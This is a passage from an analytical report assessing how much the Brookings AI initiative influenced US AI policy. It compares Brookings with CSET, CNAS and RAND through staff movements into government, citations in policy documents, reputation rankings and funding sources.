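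Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and joined Brookings before the initiative existed, so the initiative did not influence his work as a regulator. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, worked on the blueprint for an AI bill of rights as OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy. She then became a nonresident fellow at Brookings, and by October 2023 Alan Mislove held her former position at OSTP.

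Friedler's move complicates the comparison between Engler's proposals and White House policy, because Engler may have learned some of the ideas they share from people who had just left the administration. In March 2023, he and Friedler wrote a Brookings article on state AI laws with Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had also worked on the blueprint. Engler proposed the CASC five months later.

### Meserole and the AI companies

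Meserole left the initiative for an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which asked him to advance safety research, identify good safety practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support the use of AI on major social problems. The forum also announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent research on testing advanced models.

Earlier that year, the Forum's members had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping that commitment. In his job, Meserole could affect how companies carried out a policy that the government had left largely to them.

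Any such influence is the Forum's rather than Brookings's, because Meserole now represents the Forum's members. He may still use what he learned at Brookings, but companies have their own reasons for preferring one safety practice over another.

Dardari (2026), of the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that hiring these officials helps AI companies get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. Her argument only partly applies to Meserole, because he came from a think tank and had no former government colleagues to lobby. But he knew many officials from briefing them, and a Brookings background may make an industry group look more independent.

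### The Trump administration

The most prominent AI posts in the second Trump administration have gone to people from outside Brookings. Michael Kratsios, whom the Senate confirmed as director of OSTP in March 2025, had worked in the first Trump White House. His office led work on the July 2025 AI Action Plan and oversees its implementation, according to the House Science Committee (2026). David Sacks, who became the president's AI adviser, is a venture capitalist.

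In October 2026 the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

The administration has hired from at least one think tank, the Mercatus Center, where Dean Ball worked before he helped draft the Action Plan at OSTP. A Brookings scholar could also have taken a lower-level post without attracting much notice.

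Chief AI officers have a large say in how federal agencies use AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, Biden's order created these posts across the government, and Trump's budget office kept them after Trump revoked the order. But think tank scholars have had few chances to enter government through these posts. Stanford HAI (2025) studied how agencies had filled them, and FedScoop reported that 89% of the officers announced so far had a second role and that almost all were appointed from within.

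Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) found that the job mostly reinforced the existing careers of the 27 former officers it studied. Engler and Brandt differ in that they came from a think tank, but they too returned to the subjects they had researched before.

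## Citations, rankings and the comparison with CSET and CNAS

Officials can use a think tank's research without hiring its author or inviting her to testify, and a citation in a policy document may then be the only public sign that they used it. The citation shows that someone who worked on the document found the publication and thought it worth mentioning, but not how much of it they read or whether it changed anyone's mind.

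Why officials cite a paper matters more than how often they cite it. They may cite it for a statistic, a definition or a recommendation, or to disagree with it. A definition or a recommendation can shape what the government does next, but a statistic seldom does. The federal advisory committee that cited Engler in 2023 was working out how to define high-risk AI, so its citation is better evidence of influence than most.

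Statutes and executive orders seldom cite outside research, while advisory reports, which have no legal force, can cite it hundreds of times. A think tank that supplied a paragraph of Biden's executive order would get no credit in the text.

### A small count

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in March 2021. In eight pages of the January draft (pages 9 to 16, which end the introduction and explain the technology), the NSCAI cited CSET twice, Brookings once and CNAS not at all:

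| Publication | Think tank | What the commission used it for |
|---|---|---|
| *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019) | CSET | Figures on foreign students who turned down American universities |
| *Tracking AI Investment* (2020) | CSET | The rise in global AI investment over five years |
| *The Case for Growth Centers* (2019) | Brookings | The concentration of innovation jobs in five coastal cities |

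Three citations are too few to rank anyone. In these pages, the commission used think tanks for facts about the problem, and none of the citations supports a recommendation.

The Brookings citation also has little to do with the initiative. The report's lead author, Robert Atkinson, ran the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank. It published the report jointly with Brookings, and Mark Muro of Brookings Metro was a co-author. They proposed federal support for eight to ten new technology centers away from the coasts, and in 2022 Congress authorized a program of regional technology hubs. That may be a success for Muro and Atkinson, but it concerns regional development more than AI.

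The commission's membership and subject both favored Brookings' rivals. The 15 commissioners listed in NSCAI's *Final Report* include CSET's Jason Matheny and, as vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who had also led CNAS. None came from Brookings. The report's 16 chapters fall under two headings, defending America and winning the technology competition, which are closer to the work of CSET and CNAS than to Brookings' research on schools or jobs. Yet the eight pages contain no citation of CNAS. Work had little need of one because he could make his case to the other commissioners in person.

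The same applies to the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Its first two notes cite Trump's executive order and a speech by Vice President Vance. Dean Ball, formerly of Mercatus, helped draft the plan, but a search of those notes for think tanks would miss his role.

### A citation that followed its author

Ken Clark of EmployIndy cited two Brookings reports in *AI Is Not the Story We've Been Told* (2026), his written testimony for the July 2026 Senate hearing on AI and work. One was a 2024 report by Molly Kinder, Muro and others, and the other was an April 2026 report by Muro, Justin Heck and others. Heck also testified at the hearing, but no one from Brookings did.

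Clark gave more space to an article that Kinder had published in her own newsletter in May 2026. He introduced her as "formerly with Brookings". She developed much of her thinking about AI and jobs at Brookings, so it deserves some credit for her standing, but the article is hers. A search of the testimony for "Brookings" would probably still count it as a Brookings citation. Neither the article nor the two reports came from the initiative.

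Clark also used Kinder's argument to support a more reassuring claim, that AI will reshape far more jobs than it replaces. In his summary, she expects a "messy middle" in which AI causes heavy job losses in certain occupations, especially among knowledge workers, even if total employment stays fairly stable. The two views are compatible, but a senator who read only Clark's testimony might think Kinder is less worried than she is.

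He was a witness arguing for the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which senators had already introduced. The Brookings research helped him make that case, but there is no sign that it helped anyone write the bill.

### Larger counts

Overton, a company that runs a searchable database of policy documents, has much larger numbers. Its undated blog post *Spotlight on think tanks* reports that 10,920 American policy documents cite Brookings, and lists it among the think tanks that American policymakers cite most, along with RAND, the Urban Institute, the health policy group KFF and the National Bureau of Economic Research.

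That figure overstates the government's interest, because Overton counts think tanks' own publications as policy documents. RAND alone accounts for 583 of the documents that cite Brookings. A more useful figure is the number of House committee documents that cite Brookings, which is 613, compared with 393 for the Urban Institute. Even some of those citations may come from witnesses, since committees publish their written statements.

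Overton's figures cover every subject that Brookings studies, with no separate total for AI. The most cited Brookings work in the database is a paper on the causes of economic growth. Brookings has also had since 1916 to accumulate citations, while CSET opened in 2019.

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traces citations among about 2 million documents that more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organizations produced between 1998 and 2021. When government bodies cited a document that drew on at least one scientific publication, it came from a think tank more often than from any other source in the comparison. The documents they cited that had no scientific citations came mostly from other parts of government.

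The study also found that congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats were in control and right-leaning ones more when Republicans were, especially in the House. This complicates comparisons over time, because Republicans have controlled both chambers since January 2025 and many people in Washington regard Brookings as center-left. Committees could cite it less even if its research has not declined.

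Think tanks that cited scientific research more often were also cited more by other think tanks, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for age, revenue and number of publications. This may help explain CSET's success, since its reports rely heavily on data and technical research. But the result is a correlation, and better-known researchers may both read more science and attract more readers.

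The study's main results do not separate AI from other subjects or rank think tanks by name. Its data also end in 2021, three years after the initiative began and a year before ChatGPT made AI a leading subject in Congress.

### The Go To Think Tank Index

Brookings did best in a reputation survey, the 2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index from the University of Pennsylvania's Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program (2021). Brookings ranked first of 54 for AI policy and strategy, followed by Harvard's Belfer Center and CSET. CNAS came 20th, RAND 27th and the conservative Heritage Foundation 33rd.

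The ranking had three rounds:

1. The program asked more than 8,100 think tanks and about 12,800 journalists, donors and policymakers for nominations.
2. Organizations with at least ten nominations went into a survey, along with the previous year's top-ranked think tanks, which qualified automatically.
3. Expert panels reviewed the results and made the final selections.

The program invited almost 45,000 people to take a 60-question survey, and 3,974 completed at least some of it. The survey took an average of 16.3 minutes, or about 16 seconds a question. Few people could compare dozens of research programs in that time, and many probably chose names they knew. This would help Brookings, one of the most famous think tanks in the world, regardless of the quality of its two-year-old AI initiative.

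The AI list has some odd entries. OpenAI, a company that builds AI, is seventh. The Urban Institute, best known for research on housing and poverty, is fifth, one place above Stanford's institute for AI. Google DeepMind appears twice, at 18th and 32nd.

Researchers had criticized the index for years before it had an AI category. *A critique of the "Global Go-To Think Tank" rankings for 2009* (Seiler and Wohlrabe, 2010) judged its method deficient and found considerable inaccuracies. The Center for Global Development (2013) objected that the process was opaque and that some of the organizations were not think tanks in any usual sense, which was still true of the 2020 list. On Think Tanks, a website about the sector, complained that the index treated visibility as influence on policy.

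James McGann, who directed the program, admitted that voters' personal and ideological biases could affect the results. He had no budget or paid staff for the index and recommended using it alongside other measures. The 2020 edition was the last because McGann died in 2021.

David Roodman and Julia Clark of the Center for Global Development instead measured how often people cited, downloaded and followed a think tank's work. They called the result the think tank's "profile" and warned that this was not its impact. They also asked whether to judge an institution or the sum of its scholars, who may have several affiliations and change jobs. This problem is acute for Brookings. None of the counts and rankings above separates the initiative from the rest of Brookings.

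### CSET, CNAS and their people in government

CSET specializes in how AI and other new technologies affect national security, with particular attention to China, computer chips and skilled workers. It also collects its own data and has mapped where the United States trains its AI talent, where that talent is concentrated and where private investment goes. Its AGORA database gathers laws and policies on AI and tags them by subject. The entry *2025 AI Action Plan* labels the Action Plan by its risks, applications and governance strategies. Officials can use the database whether or not they agree with CSET. Brookings' planned capability hub, by contrast, is meant mainly for its own scholars.

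CSET was also more successful than the initiative at placing people in the White House. Ben Buchanan, who had led its research on AI and cybersecurity, joined OSTP in 2021, moved to the National Security Council and became Biden's special adviser on AI. He worked on the 2023 executive order and the 2024 national security memorandum. Matheny held senior posts at OSTP and the council before becoming head of RAND in 2022. Both were closer to the main decisions than Engler was.

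Saif Khan is a clearer example of someone taking ideas from a think tank into government than anyone from the initiative. At CSET he published papers in 2020 and 2021 with specific proposals for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China. He then joined the National Security Council's staff. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of both advanced chips and the equipment to make them, a policy that resembled his proposals. The idea was not CSET's alone, since the first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines.

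Brookings can claim a small share of this record. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology under Biden, had been a fellow at both Brookings and CSET. At Brookings he worked on China and international order in the Foreign Policy program, so his appointment is weak evidence of the initiative's influence.

Of the three, CNAS is closest to the Pentagon. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former CNAS adjunct fellow, directed the Pentagon office that revised the department's policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023. Paul Scharre, now a senior leader at CNAS, led the group that drafted the original 2012 policy before he joined the think tank. His work on that policy, like Tabassi's on the NIST framework, brought expertise to his later employer but should not be credited to it.

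The gap is smaller in testimony. Helen Toner of CSET testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, but the hearing was about insiders' views of AI companies, and the senators wanted to hear from her as a former OpenAI board member. The speakers at Schumer's forums included Brandt and Korinek of Brookings, as well as Huey-Meei Chang of CSET and Jack Shanahan of CNAS, who spoke in the sessions on risk and national security. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, 2025) found that, across all subjects, the Center for Strategic and International Studies testified to the House more often than any other think tank over two Congresses.

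RAND, which does most of its work under government contracts, may have had more effect on Biden's executive order than any of them. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft the order, and that the order's reporting rules for the most powerful AI models matched policies RAND had promoted. One of Politico's sources had direct knowledge of the drafting. The record contains no comparable account of Engler's or Brandt's time in government.

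Since 2025, conservative groups have had better access to the White House. Brooke Rollins and Linda McMahon, who had led the America First Policy Institute, joined Trump's cabinet as secretaries of agriculture and education. Trump gave both departments seats on his task force on AI education. Ball joined the Foundation for American Innovation after leaving OSTP. Neither group was in the 2020 AI ranking, and the America First Policy Institute did not yet exist.

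### Money and independence

Think tanks that advise on AI often take money from companies and governments with an interest in the advice. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) called AI the issue best suited to this "think-tank racket" and used CNAS as an example. The fear is more that scholars will avoid subjects that might upset a donor than that a donor will dictate a report.

Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, who work for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a less military foreign policy, added up donations to 50 American think tanks from 2019 to 2023. Where a think tank gave only a range for a donation, they used the lowest figure, so their totals are minimums. The table combines some of these with CSET's founding grant:

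| Think tank | Main AI subjects | Notable funding |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Governance, work, education, geopolitics | $17.1 million from foreign governments, 2019–2023 |
| CSET | Chips, talent, China, security | $55 million from Open Philanthropy, announced in 2019 |
| CNAS | Defense and military technology | $6.6 million from defense contractors, 2019–2023 |
| RAND | Defense and large-scale risks | $1.4 billion from the U.S. government, 2019–2023 |

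Brookings received about $3.4 million a year from foreign governments, or roughly 3 percent of its 2025 spending. Among think tanks, only the Atlantic Council received more. CNAS was second to the Atlantic Council in money from defense contractors, who sell the systems that CNAS studies.

CSET and RAND depend on a different funder, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. It gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, according to Politico. Critics said this funding had tilted the executive order toward distant dangers and away from present ones such as discrimination.

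The Quincy Institute's figures leave out most technology companies, which have the most direct interest in AI rules. For these companies, the best evidence on the initiative's funding comes from disclosure notes that Brookings attached to its articles around 2020. Microsoft supported the AIET Initiative itself, while Amazon, Google and Intel gave Brookings unrestricted money. In the same notes, Brookings said that donations did not influence its findings and that it was committed to quality, independence and impact.

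Some of the record supports Brookings. The subpoenas that Engler proposed and the audits that Turner Lee wanted would have applied to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But articles that scholars decided not to write leave no record, so nobody can rule out quieter pressure.

Foreign money has caused Brookings more embarrassment. John R. Allen, who launched the initiative, resigned as president in June 2022 after court filings revealed that the FBI was investigating whether he had secretly lobbied for Qatar in 2017, before he became president. Qatar had been a major donor to Brookings. Allen denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors closed the case, which did not involve AI, in early 2023 without charges.

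McGann thought critics made too much of such donations. In an article on the website of GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, he called a *New York Times* investigation of foreign-funded think tanks a "witch hunt" and said it had no evidence that the money had compromised them.

Freeman and Cleveland-Stout gave CNAS four stars out of five for openness about its donors, but classed Brookings as only partly transparent because it had accepted just under $4 million from nine anonymous sources in 2023. Brookings lets some individuals and foundations give anonymously, but not companies or governments, so none of that money should have come directly from a company or government. By comparison, the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reported in March that about 40 percent of the 75 think tanks the tracker now covers name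 no donors at all.
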